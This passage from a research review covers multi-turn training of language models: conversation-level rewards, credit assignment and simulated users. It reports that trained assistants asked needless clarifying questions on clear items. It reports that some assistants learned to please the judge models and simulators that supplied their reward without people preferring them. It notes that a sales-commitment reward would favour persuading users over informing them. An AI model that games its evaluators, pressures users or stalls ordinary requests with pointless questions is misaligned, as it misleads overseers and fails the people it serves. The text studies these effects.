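| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The mediator had no access to the missing pieces, so most of what the assistant needed must already have been in the conversation. One of the mediator's rules was to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's responses and speculation. Part of the improvement may therefore come from removing the assistant's guesses, as the second explanation predicts. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only about one point.

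### Too few conversations in the training data

The fourth explanation is that models have had too little practice. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *TURNWISE* that open training recipes consist mostly of single-turn examples. To measure how earlier turns affect a response, they placed up to seven related requests and their answers before an ordinary request. A judge model then compared the tested model's response with its response to the request alone. If the earlier turns made no difference, each would win half the time. The response given in conversation won 39% of the time for Olmo 3 7B, an open model, and 48% for GPT-5.2.

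Each request in this test is complete, so the lower win rates cannot come from missing details. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that models made errors when requests were explicit. They asked six models to extend a program over eight turns, and in 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, a later change broke something that had worked.

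Graf and colleagues then added artificial conversations to Olmo 3's training. They took requests from the existing data and had GPT-4.1 write related requests or paraphrases to go before each one. For preference training (DPO), a stronger model wrote the preferred final response and a weaker model wrote the rejected one. Adding 20,000 conversations to DPO raised the win rate from 35% to 44% and left scores on single-turn tests of knowledge and instruction-following almost unchanged. Adding 10,000 to supervised fine-tuning raised the win rate from 30% to 43% but lowered both single-turn scores by about five points.

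The DPO result is directly relevant to the dispute about rewards, because adding more conversations to the data narrowed the gap even with preference training on individual responses. But a model can do well on this test by answering the last request in isolation, so the result is weaker evidence that such data would help it assemble one task from several messages.

### Teaching a model to match its own single-turn answers

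In *FOUND IN CONVERSATION*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models on the harder case, where a task is spread over several turns. They reasoned that a model that can solve the snowball problem from one message already has the skill it needs and can serve as its own teacher.

In the first of the method's two stages, the model imitates example conversations in which the assistant holds off answering while information is missing, asks for a specific detail when it can tell what is needed, and answers only at the end. The final answers are correct ones the model itself wrote when it was given all the information in one message.

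In the second stage, the original model writes an answer to the complete list of pieces. The model in training holds the conversation turn by turn, writing its own earlier responses. At each position $t$ in the final answer $\mathcal{Y}$, the method compares the probabilities that the two give to the next token, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{Y}} D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p_t^{\text{list}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{conversation}}\big).$$

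$D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The model thus learns to finish a conversation as it would have answered a single message. The results on arithmetic were:

| Model | All pieces in one message | In conversation, before | In conversation, after | Share of single-turn performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 100% |
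| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 93% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 94% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 92% |

The last column compares the trained model in conversation with the original model given everything at once. The four larger models kept their single-turn accuracy, but the smallest lost almost eight points when it received the pieces as a list. After a little extra training on answer format, the models also closed most of the gap on database queries and commands to other software.

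For Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage alone raised accuracy from 45% to 56%, closing about two-fifths of the gap. It taught the model to hold off answering but also made it too hesitant, which the second stage had to correct. Accuracy reached 60% when the second stage used conversations with prewritten responses, and 72% when the model wrote its own. This difference reflects the covariate shift that Gao and colleagues warned of. Merely telling the models to wait, or having a judge decide when they could answer, helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

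### Better data or a different reward

Neither Found in Conversation nor the work on Olmo 3 uses a conversation-level reward, so the drop that Laban and colleagues measured does not prove that developers have to reward whole conversations. Methods such as CollabLLM, which reward a response based on what follows it, may also reduce the drop, but better examples can remove most of it for small models on these tasks.

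Such examples are harder to obtain for ordinary chats. Chen and colleagues split a complete instruction into parts, so they know at every turn which details are missing and what the final answer should be. A rater who reads the tenant's first message has no complete version to consult. The method succeeds partly because its data include information about later turns that human raters lack.

Waiting also works better in this test than it would with many real users, because the simulated user eventually reveals every piece whether or not the assistant asks for it. Conversations took about 5.3 turns both before and after training, so the models' questions did not bring out the information any sooner. People are less forthcoming than the simulated user. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and others in which people with a complete task to pass on through a chat mentioned all of it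 only 34% of the time.

An assistant that had learned to wait for missing details would help a tenant who was about to mention her twelve-month lease. But a tenant who thinks it is enough to say she pays monthly won't mention the lease, so the assistant has to recognize on its own that the kind of lease matters. Even if it did, these tests would score only whether its final answer was correct, not whether the tenant understood that she still owed seven months' rent.

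## Experiments that reward the whole conversation

Better training examples can teach a model to hold off answering while details are missing. Supporters of conversation-level rewards also want the model to learn, from how conversations turn out, when a question is worth the user's time. Since 2024, several teams have trained models this way. They nearly always use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, because paying people for many thousands of practice conversations would cost too much. Most of their methods also change which conversations the model practises in, so the longer reward may not be the cause of a better result.

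### How CollabLLM scores a response

Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM, a version of the open model Llama 3.1 8B, to help users write documents and programs and solve maths problems. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user. They gave it the full goal, such as the finished article, but told it to start with vague requests and make occasional mistakes.

Scoring one response takes four steps:

1. The assistant writes a response $y$ to the conversation so far, $h$.
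2. The simulated user replies and the assistant answers, for up to $w$ further turns.
3. A scoring program rates the resulting conversation as a whole.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 and averages the ratings.

In the main runs $w$ was 2, and each response got three simulated continuations. Wu and colleagues call the average the multiturn-aware reward:

$$\mathrm{MR}(y \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h, y)}\big[R^*(h, y, f \mid g)\big],$$

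where $g$ is the user's goal and $f$ is a possible continuation. This is the Q-value described earlier, estimated from a few simulated turns. The rating of a conversation $c$ has three parts:

$$R^*(c \mid g) = S(c, g) - \min\big(\lambda N(c),\, 1\big) + J(c).$$

$S$ is task success, such as whether the final maths answer is right or how closely the document matches the target article. $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each token. $J$ is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the assistant was.

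The penalty for length is capped at 1, which it reaches at 2,000 tokens with the value of $\lambda$ that the team used for programs and maths. Task success and interactivity carry equal weight, so a conversation that fails the task completely but gets full marks for interactivity receives the same reward as an equally long one that succeeds but gets no marks for interactivity.

Computing $S$ also requires a correct answer to compare with. Wu and colleagues had one for every task, but people who rate ordinary chats do not.

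Once the responses have scores, the team can run ordinary DPO on them. The conversation then continues from the best response, and the procedure repeats at the next turn. In the "online" versions, the model being trained writes the responses itself, and the program scores them during training.

### An immediate answer against a question

An example from Wu and colleagues shows why the extra turns matter. A user asks for a function that tokenizes a text file, which here means splitting it into words. The untrained model immediately writes a program that also lowercases the text and removes punctuation and common words such as "the", none of which the user asked for. The simulated user objects, but the final program still leaves out the common words and fails its tests. CollabLLM first asks which tokenizer the user prefers and how to handle errors, then writes a program that passes every test.

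The team scored the two opening responses in several ways:

| What the score measures | Which response scores higher |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the response, according to a judge model | The immediate program |
| Task success of the response alone | Neither: both score zero |
| Task success, length and interactivity of the response alone | The question, slightly |
| The same three qualities after two or three more turns | The question, by a wide margin |

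The helpfulness judge preferred the response that looked complete, as Zhang and colleagues suspect human annotators do. Measuring task success more strictly did not help, because a question to the user contains no program to test. The question's value appeared only after the user had replied and the assistant had used the reply.

Wu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so their comparison of trained models is better evidence. On the document task, they trained separate models on the three immediate scores in the table and on rewards that looked one, two or three turns ahead. The models trained on forward-looking rewards produced documents closer to the target, gave the user less text to read and scored higher on interactivity. The most informative baseline is the immediate score that combines task success, length and interactivity, because it measures the same qualities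 as the forward-looking reward and leaves out only the later turns. This is fairly direct evidence for looking ahead, but it comes from one task with one simulated user.

### How large the gains were

Wu and colleagues compared CollabLLM with the untrained model and with the same model under instructions to ask questions and be proactive. These are the results for the version trained with online DPO:

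| Measure | Untrained | Told to be proactive | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Programs: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts have in common. The reported 18.5% improvement in task performance is an average of relative gains over the proactive version. In absolute terms, the gains are 1.8 points for documents, 2 for programs and 4 for maths. With 200 maths problems, 4 points is eight more correct answers, which could be luck. The evidence is stronger because all three tasks improved and the assistant wrote less in each. But five out of six maths conversations still ended without the right answer.

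Training raised interactivity much more than task success. On a scale from 0 to 1, document similarity rose by less than 0.05 over the untrained model, while interactivity rose by 0.46. Since both count equally in the reward, most of the reward gained on documents probably came from better ratings by the judge. The judge in the tests gave its highest mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". A model that has learned to ask more questions will score well on that scale whether or not they help, so the interactivity results mostly confirm that the training worked as intended.

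### A trial with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. They first made notes on what they wanted to write, then exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant, rating it as they went.

Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people spent 10.4% less time. Sessions averaged about 28 minutes, so this saved around three minutes. About 57% of CollabLLM's users gave their finished document one of the top ratings, compared with 39% of the untrained model's users. Ratings of the untrained model fell as the conversation went on, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. One user praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of".

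The trial with real people is stronger evidence than the simulations, because participants had to answer the assistant's questions and still finished sooner. But it included no model trained on immediate rewards, so it supports CollabLLM as a whole without showing how much of the benefit came from looking ahead and how much from any training on these tasks. The minimum of eight exchanges also favoured an assistant that asks questions, because people with a more direct assistant could not stop after two.

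The participants judged their own documents, and nobody tested what they believed afterwards. A short story contains few facts to be wrong about.

### Choosing between two whole conversations

CollabLLM turns every conversation into a number. Shani and colleagues have a judge read two complete conversations that began in the same way and pick the better one. They look for an assistant that no other assistant would beat more than half the time:

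$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The judge prefers a conversation held by $\pi$ to one held by $\pi'$ with probability $P(\pi \succ \pi')$. In training, the assistant competes with itself by holding two conversations from the same start, and a model of the judge estimates which is better. The Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) algorithm then credits each response according to how the chance of winning changed after it. Unlike the Bradley-Terry formula, MTPO does not require every conversation to be scored on a single scale, so it can handle a judge who prefers conversation A to B, B to C and C to A.

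The team tested MTPO on simulated lessons. One small model played a teacher, and another played a student who learned best in a particular way, such as through discussion. The teacher had to discover what worked best for the student. The team compared MTPO with two ways of training on single responses. In one, a judge chose between two responses after considering their effect on the rest of the lesson. In the other, the team simulated the rest of the lesson after each response, and the judge chose between the two endings.

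Ordinary RLHF with a reward for whole lessons won about 60% of comparisons with either of these methods, and the best version of MTPO won 63% to 65%. A small model judged those comparisons. When Gemini Ultra, a much larger model, judged teachers with three billion parameters, RLHF on whole lessons beat single-response training 82% of the time, and MTPO won more than 90% of the time. With smaller teachers, RLHF on whole lessons won only 55% of the time.

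Surprisingly, the two single-response methods performed almost equally well, so playing each lesson to its end did not produce better labels than asking the judge to think ahead. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date as training changes the teacher, as noted earlier for Q-values. This favours methods that keep generating new conversations. They also point out that the single-response labels only compared lessons that were identical up to the response being compared, so they could not teach the model that a different opening would have been better.

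It is less clear that the winning teachers taught their students more. The judge's instructions listed qualities of a good lesson "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as enthusiasm and active participation, so a teacher could win even if the student learned nothing.

In the team's other experiment, the assistant was a car dealer and the reward was the sale price, so the assistant scored higher when the customer paid more. MTPO learned from preferences between conversations and got prices as high as reinforcement learning on the price itself.

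### How much comes from looking ahead

Gao and colleagues give the best breakdown of where the gains come from. Their method, REFUEL, branches two conversations from a shared history, as described earlier. If response $y$ leads to the finished conversation $c$ and $y'$ to $c'$, and $r$ is a reward model's score, training minimizes

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_t(y \mid h)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid h)}{\pi_t(y' \mid h)}\right] - \big[r(c) - r(c')\big]\right)^2.$$

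Here $\pi_t$ is the assistant at the start of the round and $\eta$ sets how far one round can move it. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the conversation after $y$ scores 0.3 points higher than the one after $y'$. The loss is then zero when the new assistant has raised the odds of $y$ over $y'$ by a factor of $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. DPO uses only which response was better, whereas this loss also uses how much better it was. Votes did not record that margin in the earlier example of two raters who read a request differently.

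The team trained Llama 3 8B in conversations of up to five turns with a larger Llama model as the user. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses with the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. The baselines below use REBEL, the single-turn method from which REFUEL derives:

| What training used | Average win rate | Win rate at turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Last response only, with conversations and responses from a stored dataset | 46.7% | 42.2% |
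| Last response only, with stored conversations but the model's own responses | 51.5% | 48.4% |
| Last response only, in the model's own conversations | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| Responses at any turn, scored by how the conversation ended, in stored conversations | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| The same, in the model's own conversations (REFUEL, first round) | 56.3% | 59.4% |

Training on a stored dataset made the model slightly worse than no training. Letting it write its own last response added about five points to its win rate, and practising in its own conversations added almost three more. Scoring responses by how the conversation ended added another two or three, but this step didn't test looking ahead in isolation, because the model also began to train on earlier turns. Each win rate at a single turn is based on 500 conversations and could be off by about four points. In this experiment, much of the advantage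 over the simplest per-response training came from practice in realistic conversations, which developers can provide while still rating one response at a time.

A further test suggests that the gains had little to do with finding out what users wanted. Gao and colleagues took the user's messages from existing datasets, so the user asked the same questions whatever the assistant wrote and would not have answered a clarifying question. REFUEL still won 80% of comparisons with the untrained model on one dataset, against 73% for the best single-turn method. REFUEL seems to make a model better at long conversations in general, which is useful but different from better grounding.

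### Dividing one score among the turns

Many recent methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The assistant holds several conversations that start from the same request, and conversation $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets the credit

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the responses in above-average conversations more likely. Every response in a conversation gets the same credit, so an excellent question counts as a failure if the assistant later makes an arithmetic mistake. Such accidents even out eventually, but training may need many conversations first.

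Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, try to infer which response deserved the credit. They train a second model, $\pi_\phi$, alongside the assistant, and score the response $y_k$ at turn $k$ as

$$s_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid h_k)}.$$

This is the same logarithm that DPO uses in place of a reward model. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ until $\sigma(s_1 + \dots + s_K)$ predicts the final outcome $R$, a number from 0 to 1. Responses that tend to appear in successful conversations end up with high scores, although nobody has labelled a single turn. The preferred version of the method then divides the outcome in proportion to $e^{s_k/\eta}$:

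$$R_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\eta}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/\eta}}\; R.$$

If three responses score 2, 1 and 0 and $\eta$ is 1, they receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the reward. The shares always add up to 100%, so a good response receives less when another response in the same conversation scores even higher.

The team trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, to tutor in maths, write documents and advise simulated patients. These results use one of three training algorithms that they tried, which compares each conversation with the average of the others in its group:

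| How training assigned credit | Maths: correct answers | Documents: BLEU | Medical advice: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8% | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| The full reward to every response | 29.1% | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random shares | 30.0% | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares chosen by a judge model | 28.9% | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Shares inferred from outcomes | 32.5% | 44.8 | 69.2 |

On documents and medical advice, most of the improvement came from rewarding outcomes at all, and dividing the reward more cleverly added 4 to 7 points. On maths, dividing the reward at random did slightly better than not dividing it, so a one-point difference there means little. The 34.4% improvement the paper reports on maths is in a combined score that subtracts a penalty for length. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points, and the assistant's responses shrank to less than half their previous length.

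Three experts agreed on the best and worst response in each of 32 conversations, as a check on the inferred credit. The method matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with about 16 expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro matched 58, but the judge model in the training comparison was much smaller, so a stronger judge might have closed the gap there. None of the rival methods was ordinary per-response preference training, so the experiment compares ways of dividing a conversation's reward but doesn't test whether developers need any of them.

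### Comparisons from 2026

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, compared several of these approaches on one model, Gemma 3 4B. They first worked out how much harm training on stored conversations could do. Suppose the assistant's choices differ by $\varepsilon$ at each turn from those in the stored conversations. Over $H$ turns, its total reward can then differ from that of the stored conversations by up to

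$$R_{\max}\,\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one turn. The limit is $15\,R_{\max}\varepsilon$ for five turns and $55\,R_{\max}\varepsilon$ for ten, because an early difference affects every later turn. The formula gives only the worst case, and the actual difference may be much smaller.

In Wang, Yuan and colleagues' maths conversations, the untrained model and a copy trained with CollabLLM's method both got 82.3% of problems right. Reinforcement learning on stored conversations reached 85.0%, and learning in the model's own conversations reached 89.3%. This suggests that CollabLLM's gains may not carry over to a model that already does well, but they reproduced only the offline version, which does not train the model in its own conversations.

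Training the model on its own conversations did not always help. On documents, it lowered the BLEU score from 32.2 to 26.1, which Wang, Yuan and colleagues blame on simulated users who accept bad edits. After they trained the simulator to imitate users played by a much larger model, the score rose to 34.6 and maths accuracy rose to 91.5%. The choice of simulator thus affected document scores more than the choice of reward method did.

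Rewarding the whole conversation may also not be enough to make a model converse. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on task success minus a small penalty for the user's effort. With a plain prompt, the model wrote one document or program and stopped, without using any feedback on it. In their method, the model writes a private draft, predicts how the user would reply, and revises the draft until the predicted reply sounds satisfied, then shows it to the user. During training, the simulated user also replies to the private drafts, and the model learns to predict those replies.

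| Training | Maths: correct answers | Programs: tests passed | Documents: similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 34.0% | 13.7 |
| Conversation-level reward, plain prompt | 74.1% | 48.9% | 17.9 |
| Same reward, with private drafts | 77.8% | 47.0% | 18.0 |
| Same reward, with private drafts and training to predict replies | 79.6% | 51.1% | 19.1 |

With private drafts alone, the model held much longer conversations about programs and documents, but the results hardly changed. When it also learned to predict the user's replies, scores rose on all three tasks, and users had to reply 17% less often on documents and 8% less often on programs. The scores for programs have a standard error of about three points, so the gains across all three tasks are more convincing together than any one alone. The user's next message seems to contain information that a single number at the end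 of the conversation does not.

Other teams also use the user's replies for training. *MIMESIS* (2026) turns a simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual responses. The model learns from these notes alongside a reward for the whole conversation, but doesn't have access to them when it talks to the user. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) likewise trains on the next user message as well as using it as context for the next response. On 312 tasks such as planning trips and analysing tables, its method scored 2.2 to 5.5 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning with a simulated user, depending on the measure and model size. Both methods return to feedback on single responses, but they base it on what happened afterwards.

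### The cost of needless questions

A model that learns to ask clarifying questions may also ask them when it should answer. Wu and colleagues tested this with questions about short stories, some ambiguous and others with one clear meaning. In one story, a child visits the zoo with their grandparents and then goes home. The question "Where did they go when they left?" is ambiguous because it could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child. CollabLLM's training had covered programming but not this task.

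| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 16% | 90% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 72% |

Training more than tripled how often the model asked about ambiguous questions, but it also began to query more than a quarter of the clear ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common ambiguity is. If a share $a$ of questions is ambiguous, the proportion of correct choices changes by

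$$0.366\,a - 0.181\,(1-a),$$

which is positive only when $a$ is above about one third. The calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, although a wrong guess can cost the user far more than a pointless question.

In the writing trial, people spent the most time with the assistant that was instructed to be proactive, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". People finished sooner with CollabLLM, but it also asked some of them for information they had already given. An instruction to ask questions applies equally to every conversation, while a reward based on results can in principle teach a model when to stop asking.

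Zeng and colleagues' model learned from results when to ask questions. At each turn it could ask a question, show a draft or submit its last draft. After training, it never chose to ask in maths, where the problem was complete from the start. It chose to ask 3% of the time on programs and 33% on documents, where the opening request left most of the article unspecified. When the researchers added a bonus that kept its choices more varied, it asked more often and did worse on every task. Some of that loss may come from badly timed drafts and submissions, because the bonus made its choice of action more random overall.

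## How well simulated users stand in for people

Most assistants trained on whole conversations have practised with a language model playing the user, so what they learn depends on how that model behaves. Wang, Yuan and colleagues found that retraining their simulator changed document scores more than switching reward methods did. If simulated users behave unlike people, an assistant may learn habits that work only in training.

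### Why developers simulate users, and how

Simulated users cost less than people, which matters because CollabLLM's method needs up to six user messages to score a single response. They can also return to an earlier point in a conversation as often as necessary, with no memory of what came next. People can't do this, and training requires it whenever it compares two responses to the same message.

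The simplest simulator is a finished assistant prompted to play a user with a certain goal. It requires no data from real users, and most training experiments have used it.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. The model is trained to write the user's next message from a summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far. A conversation with three user messages yields four training examples, the last of which trains the model to end the conversation. The summaries leave out details because a simulator given a complete description tends to copy it out. They got better results by starting from a model that only continues text than from a finished assistant. They also found that better assistants made worse simulated users, probably because assistants are trained to write complete,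 orderly messages, which users seldom write.

A third approach adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the simulator for behaving like a real user throughout a whole conversation. For example, *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first revises a written profile of each user until a simulated conversation resembles the real one. It then fine-tunes a model on these profiles and rewards it for sounding human, staying in character and making sense in context.

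### How simulated users differ from people

The largest comparison comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 airline and shop requests to the same customer-service assistant. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, compared simulated chats with real ones from WildChat. The first two rows below are from the WildChat comparison and the rest from the customer-service study:

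| Measure | People | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the request revealed in the first message | 56% | 70–77% |
| Words written per requirement conveyed | 34 | 77–190 |
| Short messages | 29% | 1% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15% | 49% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8% | 19% (GPT-4o) |
| Requests the assistant completed | 64% | up to 78% |

People complained when something went wrong, while simulated users tended to politely try another route. Most general-purpose models playing the user made the assistant's job easier than people did. *MIMESIS* reports an even larger gap for newer models, with the assistant succeeding 82% to 84% of the time with simulated users and 63.6% with people. But the human figure is the same as the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 as the assistant, while the simulated users talked to GPT-5.5, so part of the gap may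 come from a stronger assistant.

Better instructions may not make simulated users more like people overall. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The people in the study were also playing a part from written instructions, so they probably knew their goals better than ordinary customers do.

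Simulated users probably notice errors that people would miss, although neither comparison measured this directly. A simulator usually has the goal in its prompt and can check every response against it. The underlying model may also know more about the subject than the person it is playing. If its instructions mentioned a twelve-month lease, a simulated tenant would probably see that advice for monthly tenancies did not apply, a connection the real tenant did not make despite having signed the lease. The customer-service study provides some indirect evidence. GPT-5.1 read the same conversations and rated task success slightly lower than the people had, although it rated the quality of the interaction higher. The lower ratings for task success may only reflect a stricter standard.

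This affects $q$, the chance that a user notices and corrects a wrong reading. Suppose simulated users do so 95% of the time and real users 22% of the time, the rate at which readers rejected wrong moves in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzles. In the earlier example, answering at once is then worth

$$0.40 + 0.45 \times 0.95 \approx 0.83$$

in training, slightly more than the 0.80 for asking. With real users it is worth only 0.50. The assistant would learn to guess, and would lose 0.30 on every such request after release, even if the judge scored every simulated conversation correctly.

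Simulated users may be too polite to point out the mistakes they notice, which could offset some of this. CollabLLM learned to ask questions even though its simulated user knew the full goal, but training also rewarded interactivity directly. Simulated users who reveal most of their request at the start also give the assistant little practice at finding out what is missing.

### Simulators trained to behave like users

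GPT-4o's success rate on programming and maths problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when it worked with Naous and colleagues' simulator instead of a prompted one. Naous and colleagues interpret the lower rate as a more realistic estimate of how GPT-4o would do with people. But a simulated user can also make an assistant fail by leaving out information it needs. In Gul and colleagues' tests, the same simulator conveyed only 64% of the requirements on average, compared with 96% for real users.

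Gul and colleagues tried to get both properties at once with a simulator called UserLM-2.0. After fine-tuning it on real users' messages, they trained it with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\,\big(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}\big).$$

Quality is zero, which cancels the rest of the reward, if the simulator repeats itself, copies its instructions or starts acting as the assistant. Coverage is the share of requirements the simulator conveys, and the termination term rewards it for stopping once it has conveyed them all. Naturalness is scored by a detector, a small model that learns to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. The simulator gets this part of the reward when the detector classifies its messages as real.

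A conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the requirements, ended properly, passed the quality check and was classified as real by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. For requests with seven parts, its rate fell to 13%. The detector requirement was also lenient. The strictest detector, which specialized in each simulator's habits, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9% chance of being real, down from 25% before reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning mainly improved how well the simulator stuck to its task.

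In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated customers reach the same decisions as real ones. They used 8,040 customer-service conversations from a mobile app, which counted as successful if the customer left contact details. Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled how committed the customer seemed after each message. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the simulator for ending at the same level of commitment as the real customer and for similar rises and falls on the way, though not necessarily at the same pace.

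Real customers left their details in 51.2% of conversations, and TRACER's simulated customers did so in 50.5%. The rate for prompted general-purpose models ranged from 6% to 80%. When annotators saw a real conversation beside one with a TRACER customer, they picked out the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. They picked it out more than 98% of the time when a prompted general-purpose model had played the customer. TRACER ranked seven assistants in almost the same order as people playing customers did (rank correlation 0.955).

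This is good evidence that TRACER can be used to compare sales assistants. Using it to train an assistant that is supposed to inform people would be risky, because leaving contact details benefits the merchant whether or not the customer has understood the offer, and the simulator tracks how committed the customer is but not what the customer believes.

*MIMESIS* trains a user simulator on data that include messages whose writers reported why they sent them and what they thought of the assistant's responses, which chat logs don't record. The simulator learns to write a private thought of this kind before each message. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for showing 13 awkward habits of real users, such as keeping their standards to themselves, changing their requirements and not cooperating with clarifying questions. On a test of how closely simulated conversations follow real ones, the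 simulator scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

Its developers also trained assistants against it. These assistants averaged 29.5 points across eight kinds of task when tested with nine simulated users they had not trained with, while assistants trained against GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1. They scored higher with each of the nine. But all nine were language models, and may share habits that people lack.

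### Whether a better simulator makes a better assistant

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this with real people. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, and changed only the simulated user. For one copy, the simulated user was a prompted model, and for another it was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Two judge models, given the user's goal, scored each whole conversation. Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants at a time, choosing the better response at every turn.

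| Simulated user in training | Judges' score with the prompted user | Judges' score with the fine-tuned user | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Prompted | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

People saw no clear difference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the prompted user. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user, by a modest margin unlikely to be due to chance. In a direct comparison, it beat the other trained assistant 57.3% of the time.

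On a separate test built from real chats, making the prompted user more realistic improved the assistant trained with it. That assistant beat the untrained one 55% of the time with the basic prompt, and 61% of the time when real opening messages and varied personalities were added. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 68% of the time. Using a larger model for the prompted user brought no clear gain, but using a larger one for the fine-tuned user raised the win rate to 75%.

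A prompted simulator can be useful. CollabLLM trained its assistant with one, and people in its trial were more satisfied and finished sooner. However, its assistant was larger, and its reward was based on known correct answers as well as a judge.

How closely a simulator resembles people on average may also differ from how useful it is in training. On Zhou and colleagues' 100-point scale of resemblance, the simulator that Naous and colleagues had fine-tuned scored 62, below the best prompted model's 76, while people scored 93 when compared with one another. Yet Suh and colleagues built their successful simulator in much the same way. The scale was based on customer-service requests full of names and order numbers, which small fine-tuned models have trouble keeping track of. Open-ended writing depends less on such details and more on coping with vague or unexpected replies.

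The trial with 283 people is the only direct evidence here that a more realistic simulator produces an assistant people prefer. Neither TRACER nor UserLM-2.0 has yet been used to train an assistant in its developers' published experiments, and the assistants trained with MIMESIS interacted only with simulated users. Participants in the 283-person trial judged responses as they appeared, so the trial did not test whether anyone ended up better informed. This matters because, in a trial of medical advice, results with simulated patients did not predict how real users would fare.

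### Exploiting the simulator or the judge

The scores in the table above also show how an assistant can exploit the simulated user it trains with. Both trained assistants scored about 88.6 with the prompted user, so a developer who tested them only with that user could not have told them apart. With the fine-tuned user, their scores were almost ten points apart. The assistant trained with the prompted user had learned to handle cooperative, predictable replies and did worse when users withheld information or were unclear. Suh and colleagues also tracked an assistant trained with a prompted user that started from real opening messages. In conversations with the fine-tuned user, this assistant fell further behind the one trained with that user as the conversations got longer.

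The judges scored the assistant trained with the prompted simulated user 12 points higher than the untrained assistant, even when both were tested with the unfamiliar fine-tuned user, but people did not prefer it. The same judges had supplied its reward during training, so part of the disagreement may be that it learned to write what they liked. The difference in tasks may also matter, since people did only writing tasks while the judges scored a wider range.

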